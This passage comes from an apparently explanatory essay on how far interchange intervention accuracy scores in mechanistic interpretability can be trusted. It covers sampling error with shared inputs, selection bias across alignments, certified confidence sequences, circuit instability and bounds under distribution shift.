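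Such inputs can be easy to find. Someone who tries 5,000 random inputs has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and a hint such as "try romantic objects" makes the search much shorter. Testers can also use such hints to direct part of their sample at suspected failures.

### Mistakes, rare words and attacks in tests of IIA

There is much less evidence about IIA itself. Researchers often remove the inputs the network gets wrong before testing any swaps, and even when they don't, there may be too few errors to study. For example, the name-completion scores in *Circuit Condensation* come from 200 pairs of prompts per random seed. At the error rate Zhang and colleagues measured, those 400 prompts would include only three or four errors.

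One result suggests that swaps using a learned alignment can produce the right answer where the network itself is wrong, much as circuits do. Swapping the network's entire final state reproduces its answer on the source, right or wrong, so these swaps succeed exactly as often as the network answers the sources correctly. In experiments by Tanyel and Ayvaz, the median success rate of these swaps was between 0.93 and 0.97, depending on the model. The median for swaps along directions learned by DAS with its usual training objective was between 0.96 and 1.00.

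Some of the learned swaps must therefore have produced the right answer where the network's own state would have produced a wrong one. Tanyel and Ayvaz looked at 1,103 cases in which the learned swap had an inflated effect. It was significantly more accurate than swapping the whole state in 555 of these cases and significantly less accurate in 13. So a higher IIA can come with a worse account of the network's errors.

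The best evidence on rare inputs is the word-copying experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues, in which swaps between common and rare words worked as well as swaps within either group. The smallest model was still much less accurate on rare words, scoring 30% on the rarest group in the main comparison and 67% on the most common. Its IIA was 0.47, close to its ordinary accuracy on the same examples. This score seems to reflect how often the model makes mistakes, and there is no sign that it copies rare words by a different mechanism.

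That result is reassuring but narrow. The swaps replaced the whole state at the last position, so they tested an algorithm with no intermediate steps. The main comparison left out the rarest words because too few were suitable. The researchers also tested each group of words separately, so this experiment can't show what happens to a rare kind of input in a mixed sample.

No study has yet measured IIA separately on the inputs a network gets wrong, or searched for inputs chosen to make it fail. When IIA is 0.85, 15% of swaps fail, so finding one failure proves little. It would be more useful to look for a recognisable kind of input on which nearly all swaps fail, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did when they sorted a circuit's failures by object and place. Researchers who have kept the outcome of every swap could start by sorting their failures in the same way, and by separately counting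 the pairs in which the network got the base or the source wrong without an intervention.

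## How precisely the score is known

An accuracy of 0.85 could come from 170 successes in 200 swaps or from 17,000 in 20,000. In both cases it is an estimate of the success rate over all the swaps that the test distribution could produce. The fourth premise is that this estimate is close to the true rate. It can be far off even when every new input comes from the same source as the tested ones.

### Independent pairs

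In the simplest test, researchers draw a new base and a new source for every swap. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. An exact binomial interval contains every true rate that would make the observed count reasonably likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.90 for 170 successes in 200 swaps, and from 0.826 to 0.872 for 850 in 1,000. Here, 95% means that if researchers repeated the test many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

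Asiaee also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which covers any score between 0 and 1, including graded measures of how similar two outputs are. For n independent pairs, the estimate lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence δ is 0.05, and 1,000 pairs give a half-width of 0.043, about twice that of the binomial interval. To get the half-width down to 0.03, a researcher needs

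$$n \ge \frac{\ln(40)}{2\times 0.03^2} \approx 2{,}050$$

pairs. The exact binomial interval needs only about 580 if the score turns out to be 0.85. Hoeffding's inequality is more demanding because it allows for the most variable scores possible, but researchers can use it to plan a test without guessing the result.

### Pairs that share inputs

Testing 2,050 independent pairs takes 4,100 different inputs. Researchers often have far fewer, so they use each input in many pairs. One hundred inputs make 4,950 unordered pairs. If a researcher treats these as independent, the binomial formula gives a standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, of

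$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{4950}} \approx 0.005.$$

The score would then be accurate to about one percentage point. But if 7.8% of all possible inputs are bad and fail in every swap, as in the earlier example, the real standard error is about 0.050, ten times as large.

This is because the score depends entirely on how many of the 100 inputs are bad. The average is 7.8, but one sample might easily contain 5 and another 11. With 5 bad inputs, 4,465 of the 4,950 pairs succeed and the score is 0.90. With 11, only 3,916 succeed and the score is 0.79. As with rare inputs, testing more pairs of the same 100 inputs doesn't help.

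Statisticians call an average over all pairs in a sample a U-statistic. The term dates from Hoeffding's 1948 paper, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, which studied the variance of such averages. *Lecture 25* (Rinaldo and Mesner, 2016) derives the variance from how much any two pairs overlap.

- Two pairs with no input in common are independent, so they add nothing to the variance beyond their own contributions.
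- Two pairs that share one input tend to succeed or fail together. Their covariance is ζ₁, the variance of an input's own success rate over all possible partners.
- A pair compared with itself contributes ζ₂, the ordinary variance of a single success or failure.

Each pair shares exactly one input with 2(n − 2) others, so the variance of the score is

$$\frac{2(n-2)\,\zeta_1+\zeta_2}{\binom{n}{2}}.$$

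In the example, a good input succeeds with 92.2% of partners and a bad one with none, so ζ₁ = 0.922² × 0.922 × 0.078 = 0.0611. A single pair has variance ζ₂ = 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.127. With n = 100, the score's variance is (196 × 0.0611 + 0.127)/4,950 = 0.00245, which gives a standard error of 0.0495. The binomial formula omits the 196 × 0.0611 term, which is almost a hundred times larger than the 0.127 it keeps.

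The 4,950 pairs therefore give about as much precision as 52 independent ones. This is close to the worst case, because Rinaldo and Mesner also show that the variance can't exceed that of n/2 independent pairs, which is 50 here. In the best case, failures are spread evenly, so every input has the same success rate, ζ₁ is zero and the binomial formula is correct.

The damage can be worse when bases and sources come from separate lists. *Lecture 7* (Duchi, Han and Wu, 2019) defines a two-sample version of the U-statistic that fits this design. If a researcher swaps each of 20 sources into each of 1,000 bases, one bad source spoils 5% of the swaps, so the score depends mostly on which 20 sources the researcher happened to draw. The table compares four designs with the same share of bad inputs.

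| Design | Swaps | Standard error by the binomial formula | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,950 independent pairs | 4,950 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 |
| All pairs of 100 inputs | 4,950 | 0.0051 | 0.0495 |
| All pairs of 512 inputs | 130,816 | 0.0010 | 0.0219 |
| 20 sources, each with 1,000 bases | 20,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0558 |

The third design uses the same sample size as the graphs in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. Even with 130,816 pairs, a 95% interval would extend about four percentage points on either side of the score.

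Researchers who have kept the outcome of every swap can estimate the right standard error without knowing which inputs are bad. They calculate each input's success rate, take the standard deviation of these rates, double it, and divide by the square root of the number of inputs. In the example, this gives 2 × 0.247/10, or 0.0495 again. If failures are spread evenly across inputs, this method slightly overstates the standard error, because each input's rate is a noisy estimate.

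An auditor who has only the score and the number of distinct inputs can use a cruder rule. *A Note on Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics* (Pitcan, 2017) proves that Hoeffding's inequality still holds if n is half the number of inputs, rounded down. The proof shuffles the inputs and cuts the list into separate pairs, which are independent, so the inequality applies to the average over those pairs. The average over all pairs is the mean of these smaller averages across every possible shuffle, and taking the mean cannot make large errors more likely than the bound allows. For 100 inputs the guaranteed half-width is 0.19, so an observed score of 0.85 is compatible with any true rate above about 0.66.

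### The best of twenty alignments

An interval for a single score also assumes that the researcher would have reported the score whatever its value, but researchers try many alignments and report the one that scores highest.

Suppose that a researcher tries 20 alignments at different layers and with different numbers of dimensions, and that all of them have a true accuracy of 0.80. The researcher tests each one on its own 200 independent pairs. Each score has a standard error of

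$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028.$$

The largest of 20 independent, normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score averages about 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.028 = 0.85. Any one alignment has about a 4% chance of scoring 0.85 or higher, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is almost 60%.

All 20 tests are sound, and the bias comes only from choosing which one to report. The bias would be smaller if the researcher tested every alignment on the same pairs, because similar alignments tend to fail on the same swaps. Using more pairs would also reduce it, and with 2,000 pairs per alignment, the best score would average only about 0.817.

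One remedy is to widen the intervals. The Bonferroni correction, which Asiaee recommends as a simple option, divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. With 20 alignments, each interval may be wrong only 0.25% of the time, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 3,710 pairs per alignment, instead of 2,050, for a half-width of 0.03.

It takes less work to choose the highest-scoring alignment first and then test it on new pairs. Since these pairs played no part in the choice, the expected score is the true 0.80, however many alignments the researcher tried. This works only once for each set of new pairs, because a researcher who dislikes the new score and tests another alignment on the same pairs is again choosing between scores.

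### Training, tuning and held-out pairs

DAS needs three separate sets of pairs. It learns its directions from the training pairs. Researchers then use the tuning pairs to compare layers, numbers of dimensions, training settings and random seeds. Only the third set, held out from both steps, gives an unbiased score.

The training and test sets should contain different inputs, not just different pairs. If a researcher makes 4,950 pairs from 100 inputs and holds out a random fifth of them, nearly every held-out pair consists of two inputs that also appear in training pairs. Holding out 20 of the 100 inputs avoids this. The remaining 80 make 3,160 training pairs and the 20 make 190 test pairs, while the 1,600 pairs that mix the two groups go unused. However, this test set is much smaller, and its 190 pairs still aren't independent.

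*MIB* builds the separation into a public benchmark. Researchers get training and validation data, plus a public test set for trying out methods quickly. The organisers keep a second test set private, and researchers must submit their alignments to be scored on it. In the name-completion task, the private set also has names and objects that don't occur in the public training or test data.

The score can also vary with the choice of layer. In the benchmark, DAS searched an 8-billion-parameter Llama model doing two-digit addition for the variable that records whether to carry a one. Its accuracy averaged 54% over layers and reached 65% in the best layer. Much of this gap is probably real, since layers store different things, but the 65% is still higher than a typical layer's score because it was selected as the best. Even the average is partly selected, because the benchmark uses the best-scoring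 position in the prompt at each layer.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

People also look at results while a test is running, and may stop when the score looks good or focus on the kinds of swap that seem to be failing. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity accounts for both choices, which ordinary confidence intervals don't.

The researcher first states a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. The target is the average score over both distributions, which for IIA is the true rate. If the researcher defines the inputs as random draws from a fixed pool of 100, the confidence interval may be narrow and valid, but it applies only to those 100 inputs, not to the wider population they came from.

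An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate at a single sample size chosen in advance. If the researcher computes the interval at ten evenly spaced points as the data come in, the chance that at least one of the intervals misses is about 19%. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The researcher can therefore stop collecting data at any point, for any reason, without losing that guarantee.

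One way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the 5% among all possible sample sizes. The interval after n tests gets an error allowance of

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

and these allowances add up to δ even if the test never ends. Using δₙ in Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 0.095 after 1,000 tests, compared with 0.043 for a fixed sample size. Reaching 0.03 takes about 12,840 tests instead of 2,050.

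Once some swaps have failed, a researcher may want to test more like them, but an unweighted average of the results would then make the score too low. Asiaee's method draws most interventions from the stated distribution and a share α from a second distribution aimed at likely failures. It then weights each result by the intervention's probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the mixture.

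Suppose a suspicious kind of swap makes up 1% of the stated distribution and 50% of the second distribution, and α is 0.3. These swaps make up 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50% = 15.7% of tests. In 1,000 tests, the researcher sees about 157 of them instead of 10, but each counts as 0.01/0.157 = 0.064 of a test, so the weighted average still estimates the original target. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), or 1.43 here, so a single unusual result can't dominate the score. The method reweights interventions, including the choice of source, but the base inputs must still come from the stated distribution.

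**Betting.** Hoeffding's inequality gives the same half-width whether the tests almost always succeed or succeed half the time. Betting intervals are narrower when results vary little. For every candidate value m of the true failure rate, the method follows an imaginary gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that m is wrong. After each test, the capital is multiplied by

$$1+\lambda\,(B-m),$$

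where B is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is a stake that the gambler sets before seeing the result. If m is the true rate, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore rejects every m whose gambler reaches 20. The remaining values form a 95% interval that stays valid under repeated looking.

To certify an accuracy of at least 0.90, the method must reject a failure rate of 0.10. It allows a stake of at most one half, so each success can multiply the capital by up to 1.05. At full stake, 62 successes in a row are enough, since 1.05⁶² is just over 20. Asiaee's version starts with a stake of zero and raises it quickly, so it needs 64. With the confidence sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality, certifying even a perfect explanation took 889 tests.

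Asiaee checked the guarantee by simulating a researcher who looks at the interval after every ten tests and stops as soon as it excludes a value chosen in advance. At the 95% level, the betting interval contained the true rate in 96.6% of 500 runs.

### What the method showed on MNIST and GPT-2

The first experiment used a network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits with over 98% accuracy. The explanations were smaller versions of the network, not short algorithms. They kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and the researcher used four methods to choose which units to keep or how to merge them. In each test, the researcher took two images and swapped each retained unit with probability p, in both the original network and the smaller one. A test succeeded if the two networks then output the same digit.

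| Explanation with 256 units | Accuracy at p = 0.5 | Accuracy at p = 0.1 | Tests to certify 0.90 at p = 0.1: Hoeffding | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the most variable units | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merges units | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Keeps random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

The explanation that keeps the units that vary most scores 0.689 when a test swaps about 128 units and 0.990 when it swaps about 26. The half-width at p = 0.5 was 0.046, so sampling error can't explain a gap of 0.30. A score of 0.85 alone could therefore come from a poor explanation under mild swaps or a good one under severe swaps. For an algorithm with a few named variables, the corresponding choice is which variables to swap and how many at once.

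The score also depended on how agreement was measured, but only under severe swaps. In a separate comparison at p = 0.5, one explanation scored 0.674 when the test compared only the recognised digits and 0.578 when it compared the networks' full probabilities. At p = 0.2 or below, the intervals for the different measures overlapped.

Narrower intervals can also show which of two versions is better. Asiaee tested the merged and random versions on the same swaps at p = 0.5 and estimated that their failure rates differed by 0.033. The uncertainty in that difference was 0.067 using Hoeffding's inequality, too large to tell which version was better, but 0.016 using the betting interval, small enough to favour merging.

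Aiming the sampling at failures was less successful. Asiaee compared ordinary sampling with two kinds of aimed sampling, one based on the network's weights and one that learned from earlier failures, using five random seeds for each. To show that a poor explanation scored below 0.70, ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 tests, the weight-based version 201 and the learning version 118. To certify a score of at least 0.90 for an explanation that scored about 0.92, the medians were 1,217, 1,708 and 3,800, in the same order. These experiments give little reason to expect aimed sampling to save tests, although it could still help in studying a suspected kind of failure that ordinary sampling would rarely draw.

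The GPT-2 experiment used the name-completion task and a different score from IIA. It copied the activations of 3 to 13 attention heads from a normal prompt into a run on an altered one. The score was the share of the model's preference for the right name that this restored, capped at 1. All the circuits scored between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the uncertainty was about 0.070 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.005 with betting. Certifying a score of 0.90 for the 13-head circuit took 1,875 tests with Hoeffding's inequality and 102 with betting.

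Counting any value above 1 as 1 keeps the score within the range the method requires, but it also hides inflated effects, such as the 140.7% that Makelov and colleagues measured for a learned direction. More generally, Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes an estimate reliable but can't show that the chosen score captures how the network works.

### Explanations that change with the sample

All of these intervals are for one fixed explanation. If researchers repeated the whole study with new data, they might find a different explanation, and an interval around the first one's score would not account for that possibility. Two recent papers measure this kind of instability for circuits.

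Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much individual connections in GPT-2 small matter for single inputs. Even when calculated exactly, a connection's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. Estimates from fast approximations, which most circuit searches use, varied by more than their average size.

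Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search on 100 resampled datasets for each of three models and three tasks. Each resampled dataset draws examples from the original one with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The overlap was higher, at 0.790, when they generated new datasets, even though resampling is supposed to imitate new data. The 0.561 may therefore understate the overlap between circuits found in separate studies. They tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

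The researcher's choice of settings could matter even more. In one Llama model, changing how the search combined examples and replaced activations produced a circuit that had an overlap of only 0.086 with the original, though the two circuits had just 10 and 28 connections.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate the instability that better methods can reduce from the rest. They changed how the search estimates a connection's importance, so that the estimate follows the actual change in activation between two inputs instead of assuming a steady change. Circuits found on different samples of 1,000 prompts then overlapped at least as much as before. But the model used different circuits for prompts with different sentence patterns, with almost no overlap between some groups of patterns. More data would not remove that difference, because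 it comes from the model rather than the sample.

They also found that a circuit's score can vary wildly between single prompts, and that this can be harmless. The score is a ratio with the model's own response as the denominator, so when that response is small, even a slight mismatch makes the score extreme. IIA doesn't divide by the model's response, so it doesn't vary for this reason.

DAS searches for directions rather than sets of connections, so findings about the instability of circuits do not carry over to it directly. But DAS also learns from a finite sample and starts from random directions, so its results can vary too. Researchers can measure this variation by repeating the whole search with new training pairs and seeds, then testing every resulting alignment on held-out inputs. If the scores range from 0.75 to 0.90, an interval of 0.82 to 0.88 around one of them is correct for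 that alignment but understates how much the method's scores vary.

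## What carries over to a different distribution of inputs

The confidence intervals for a score of 0.85 cover only swaps drawn by the same rule as the tested ones. Someone who applies the algorithm to other inputs relies on the fifth premise, that new inputs resemble the tested ones. The score still limits how many swaps can fail when the same inputs occur in different proportions. Without a further assumption, we can't infer anything from the score about inputs the test could never have drawn.

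### The same inputs in different proportions

Let t(x) be the probability that the test draws input x, and u(x) the probability that x occurs in use. Let f(b, s) be 1 if the swap from source s into base b fails, and 0 if it succeeds. The failure rate in the test is

$$\sum_{b,s} t(b)\,t(s)\,f(b,s) = 0.15.$$

Suppose that no input becomes more than W times as frequent, so u(x) ≤ W·t(x) for every x. A pair contains two inputs, so it becomes at most W² times as frequent, and the new failure rate satisfies

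$$\sum_{b,s} u(b)\,u(s)\,f(b,s) \;\le\; W^2 \times 0.15.$$

For W = 2, at most 60% of swaps fail. Once W exceeds about 2.6, the bound is above 100% and is uninformative. If only the bases change and the sources still come from the test distribution, the bound is W × 0.15, which is 30% for W = 2 and stays below 100% until W reaches about 6.7.

Failures can reach these limits. Suppose swaps fail exactly when base and source both belong to a group that makes up 38.7% of inputs, which gives a failure rate of 0.387² = 0.15. If that group becomes twice as frequent, it makes up 77.5% of inputs, and 60% of swaps fail. Other patterns of failure raise the rate less. Doubling the frequency of the 78 bad inputs in the earlier example raises it from 15% to 29%. In the example with groups of 82 and 918, the rate cannot exceed 50%, because at most half of all random pairs have one input from each group.

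Researchers who have kept the outcome of every swap, and who know how frequent each input will be in use, can estimate the new failure rate directly by weighting each result by u(b)u(s)/t(b)t(s). An outside party who has only the score must use the worst-case bound and allow for sampling error. With 850 successes in 1,000 independent swaps, the true failure rate could be as high as 17.4%, which raises the bound for W = 2 from 60% to 70%.

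W can be large even when the distribution hardly changes. If a rare kind of input goes from 0.1% to 1% of the total, W is 10 and the first bound is useless. A better measure here is the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. In this example d is only 0.009. It is possible to draw a test input and a new input together in such a way that they are identical with probability 1 − d. Base and source are then both identical with probability (1 − d)², and the outcome of the swap can change only in the remaining cases. The new failure rate is therefore at most

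$$0.15 + 1 - (1-d)^2,$$

which is roughly 0.15 + 2d when d is small. The rare kind of input can raise the failure rate to at most 16.8%. If only the bases change, the limit is 0.15 + d.

This second bound is still useful when the new inputs include some that the test could not have drawn, as long as those are rare. If one new input in ten is of an untested kind and the others occur in the same proportions as before, d is 0.1 and at most 34% of swaps fail. Both bounds are always valid, so an auditor can calculate both and use the lower one.

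### Groups that may fail entirely

The same reasoning applies to a group of inputs within the test. If the group makes up a share g of the bases, its failure rate is at most 0.15/g, a limit it reaches when every failed swap has a base from the group. A group with half of the bases can fail on up to 30% of its swaps, and a group with 15% or less can fail on all of them.

In the adder for numbers from 1 to 10, inputs with X = 10 make up a tenth of the bases. If every swap into these inputs failed, along with 5.6% of the other swaps, the score would still be 0.85. The score therefore doesn't guarantee that any swap will succeed for someone whose inputs all have X = 10. If the sources come from the same group as the bases, the failure rate within the group is at most 0.15/g², where g is the group's share of all inputs, so every internal swap could fail even in a group containing 38% of inputs.

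A higher score carries over much further.

| Score | Most swaps that can fail if W = 2 | Bound on both inputs is empty from | Largest group of bases that may fail entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 60% | W = 2.6 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 20% | W = 4.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 4% | W = 10 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 0.4% | W = 32 | 0.1% |

These limits all concern swaps. To limit wrong predictions of the network's ordinary outputs, an auditor has to start from how often the algorithm and the network agree on ordinary runs. An ordinary run has only one input, so the factor is W, not W². If the two disagree on 1% of ordinary runs in the test and W = 2, they disagree on at most 2% of ordinary runs under the new distribution. A group of inputs can fail entirely only if it makes up 1% or less of the ordinary runs in the test.

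### Inputs the test could never draw

A sum such as 40 + 7 + 212 has a test frequency of zero, so no finite W covers it. If all new inputs are of this kind, d is 1 and the second bound also rules nothing out.

Theories of machine learning have the same gap. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes a network that has learned to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and then receives a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow. Nobody expects the yellow pixel to make the network call cats dogs, but the classical bounds from the 1980s can't rule this out, because they assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Explaining why networks usually cope with such a change requires something else, such as an account of which solutions the learning method favours.

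### Two inputs that always match

The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* uses a very small example to show why a perfect score doesn't close this gap.

1. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1. It copies the first into an internal unit and outputs that unit's value. The second input has no effect on the output.
2. The test uses only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the two inputs always match.
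3. The proposed algorithm reads the second input, stores it in a variable and outputs the variable.
4. The researcher aligns this variable with the unit that holds the first input.

After a swap, the network outputs the first value in the source input, and the algorithm outputs the second. These values are equal in both tested inputs, so all four pairs succeed and IIA is 1. The algorithm is therefore an exact abstraction of the network on the tested inputs, even though it reads the wrong value.

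| Input | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The same mistake can produce a score of 0.85. Suppose the two inputs differ in 15% of test cases. A swap fails exactly when the source is one of these cases, so 85% of swaps succeed. If the inputs are independent coin tosses when the model is in use, they differ half the time and half of the swaps fail. If they always differ, every swap fails. In this example, the algorithm also mispredicts ordinary outputs at the same rates.

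The post's author argues that matching the network on every input under consideration isn't enough to make the algorithm valid, because interpretability aims to find out how a network works, and perhaps to use that knowledge elsewhere. Someone who discovers that a network adds its two inputs can predict its output for any new pair of numbers, whereas the algorithm in the puzzle gives wrong predictions as soon as the inputs differ. The author suspects that this is a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction, but doesn't argue for that stronger claim.

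A commenter on the post generalises the example. For any algorithm that passes a test on n inputs, one can construct another network that behaves identically on all n and differently on input n + 1. The author agrees and finds this unsurprising, since causal abstraction never guaranteed anything about untested inputs. The author also suggests that interpretability researchers should think harder about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. The author's own complaint is that the algorithm misdescribes the network even on the two inputs where it predicts correctly.

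Another reply is that an explanation can be good even if it holds only on a narrow range of inputs, because networks do learn mechanisms that work for typical inputs and break on unusual ones. On this view, the explanation should include the conditions under which it holds, in this case that the two inputs are equal. The author accepts that this condition would make the predictions correct, but denies that it would make the explanation a good one.

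The stated condition is enough for an outside party who only wants predictions. Given (0, 1), they would know that the algorithm doesn't apply, and would make no prediction instead of a wrong one. However, the researcher has to notice the condition first. It is obvious when there are two inputs, but in ordinary text two features might always occur together without anyone realising. Changing only the second input would expose the mistake, but this requires running the network on (0, 1), an input outside the test. The post's definition doesn't require this check, because it only involves interventions on variables between the input and the output.

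### Why test results alone are not enough

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* for predicting a quantity Y from measurements X after an intervention has moved X outside the range seen in the data. They assume that the data determine exactly how Y depends on X within that range, and that the dependence is continuous everywhere. For any prediction rule, there is still a model that fits all the data but makes the rule's worst-case error exceed the best achievable one by an arbitrarily large amount. This is because two continuous functions can agree throughout the observed range and differ outside it, so more data from inside the range would not help.

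Prediction becomes possible again if the values inside the range determine the whole curve. This is true of straight lines, and of curves that continue in a straight line beyond the data, as Christiansen and colleagues assume. A weaker assumption, that the curve is never steeper than some slope K, gives an approximate guarantee. At a distance δ from the nearest observed point, one curve can have risen by at most Kδ and another fallen by at most Kδ, so they differ by at most 2Kδ. If the data cover inputs from 1 to 10 and K is 1, two curves that agree on the data can differ by up to 4 at an input of 12. This bound is useful when small errors are acceptable, but not for IIA, which counts a sum that is wrong by 1 as a failure.

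These results limit what anyone can infer from the test alone. A developer with access to the network can run it on 40 + 7 + 212 and check the answer, but an outside party with only the score can't.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the same principle to interpretability. If setting some activations to a chosen value makes a language model refuse harmful requests, researchers may conclude that the intervention changes refusals under the conditions they tested, but not that it will also work against new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them, and found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. A recurring pattern was generalising from a single distribution of inputs. They recommend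 borrowing from the theory of transportability, which is used to work out when a causal effect measured in one population will also hold in another.

### Limits on the worst case

One way to avoid depending on the input distribution is to limit the largest error instead of the average. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) compare the result of intervening on the detailed system and then translating to the algorithm's variables with the result of translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. They measure the distance between the two results for every permitted intervention and every setting of the external conditions, which for a network are its inputs. If the largest distance is at most α, the algorithm is an α-approximate abstraction.

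The limit covers each input separately, so it holds however often each input occurs. Suppose the adder's output after a swap is never more than 2 away from the algorithm's answer. This remains true even if people use only the inputs with the largest errors. It is also true of ordinary runs, because swapping an input with itself leaves the run unchanged.

Only a perfect IIA score gives a useful limit of this kind, because a single failed swap counts as the largest possible distance. A useful α requires a graded measure of distance, such as the size of the error in a sum. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of measure open because it depends on which errors matter to the user.

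Beckers and colleagues also warn that the worst case can be too strict a standard. The ideal gas law, for example, describes gases in equilibrium, and nobody rejects it because it fails elsewhere. Someone who sets a room's temperature to 70°F isn't thinking of a room with one superheated corner and the rest frozen. They therefore define several compromises, including one that takes the worst intervention but averages over external conditions. For the name-completion algorithm whose two variables scored 0.995 and 0.645, this kind of standard would give 0.645. An auditor could rely on that figure if the variable people care about changed, but not if the inputs changed.

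A random sample can't establish a worst case. If all 1,000 swaps in a test succeed, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%, and the failures could all involve the inputs that someone later uses.

### Testing every input

Beckers and colleagues assume that there are finitely many variables and values, so researchers could in principle test every case. Testing the adder for numbers from 1 to 10 takes a million swaps, while testing the logical formulas that Pîslar and colleagues studied, which have 64 possible inputs, takes only 4,096 for each variable. After a complete test, researchers know which swaps fail and can calculate the failure rate for any distribution over those inputs. If no swaps fail, that rate is zero for every such distribution.

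But anyone who can test every swap can also record every ordinary output, which takes only 1,000 runs for the adder. A table of those outputs predicts the network's behaviour perfectly within the tested range, so anyone who has it doesn't need the algorithm for prediction. An algorithm is most useful for prediction when there are too many inputs to list, such as the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

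### A mechanism that stays the same

The remaining option is to assume that the network uses the same mechanism on new inputs as on the tested ones. Causal prediction often depends on a similar assumption. When an intervention changes one variable, the mechanisms that set the other variables stay the same, so a rule that predicts an outcome from its direct causes still works.

In a network with fixed weights, each unit responds to the units before it in the same way whatever the input. The same need not be true of the algorithm's variables, because each value of a variable stands for many different states of the network.

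*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates the problem with insurance plans. A claim has a 90% chance of approval under one cheap plan and a 10% chance under another. One company's cheap plans are 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, and a rival's are the reverse. A customer with a cheap plan therefore has a 74% chance of approval at the first company and 26% at the second. The effect of "a cheap plan" changes if customers move from one company to the other, although neither plan has changed.

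To avoid this, a variable must satisfy what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition, which lets two detailed states share a value only if they have the same effects later on. In the adder, 4 + 5 and 2 + 7 both give X + Y = 9. If the later layers respond differently to the two resulting states, the success rate for "X + Y = 9" depends on how often each pair occurs. Swaps can reveal such differences among the tested inputs, but we have to assume that the condition holds for new ones.

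The network must also give a new input the right value. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses the example of a child who can judge whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the same skill to work for a pair of arrows. The child would have to register whether the arrows point the same way, and use that judgement as they used the one about faces. If the child fails, the intermediate judgement may have represented only sameness of the objects in the original test, rather than sameness in general.

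For 40 + 7 + 212, the corresponding questions are whether the aligned part of the network holds 47 and whether later layers add 212 to it. Experiments on shifted inputs can test both, but a score from sums of small numbers can't. The paper raises the question of whether a variable found by a method such as DAS might exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. It argues that an algorithm is a good guide to behaviour on new inputs only if the alignment uses parts that are native to how the network works. Linear alignments may approximate this reasonably well, but according to the paper, the right restriction probably varies between systems and tasks. With unrestricted alignments, a perfect score gives no reason to expect transfer, since Sutter and colleagues proved that any correct algorithm can get one.

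Another approach assumes less about the mechanism and more about where the new inputs come from. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2022) studies stable predictors, meaning ones that work equally well in several environments, such as datasets collected under different conditions. A predictor can be stable across every training environment and still fail in the next, for instance because two causal effects happened to cancel out in all the training environments. If the training environments were all the same, stability across many of them shows no more than success in one. For linear models, the paper recovers a guarantee by assuming that training and future environments are drawn at random from the same collection. With enough training environments, a predictor that is stable across them will then probably be stable in a new one.

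An auditor could apply this idea by sampling kinds of input as well as individual inputs. Suppose a developer lists several hundred sentence patterns, picks 20 at random, and finds that the algorithm meets a fixed standard on all 20. The developer can then be 95% confident that it meets that standard on at least 86% of the patterns in the list. This result covers untested patterns in the list, but it applies to future inputs only if they use those same patterns.

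## Experiments that use internal mechanisms to predict behaviour on shifted inputs

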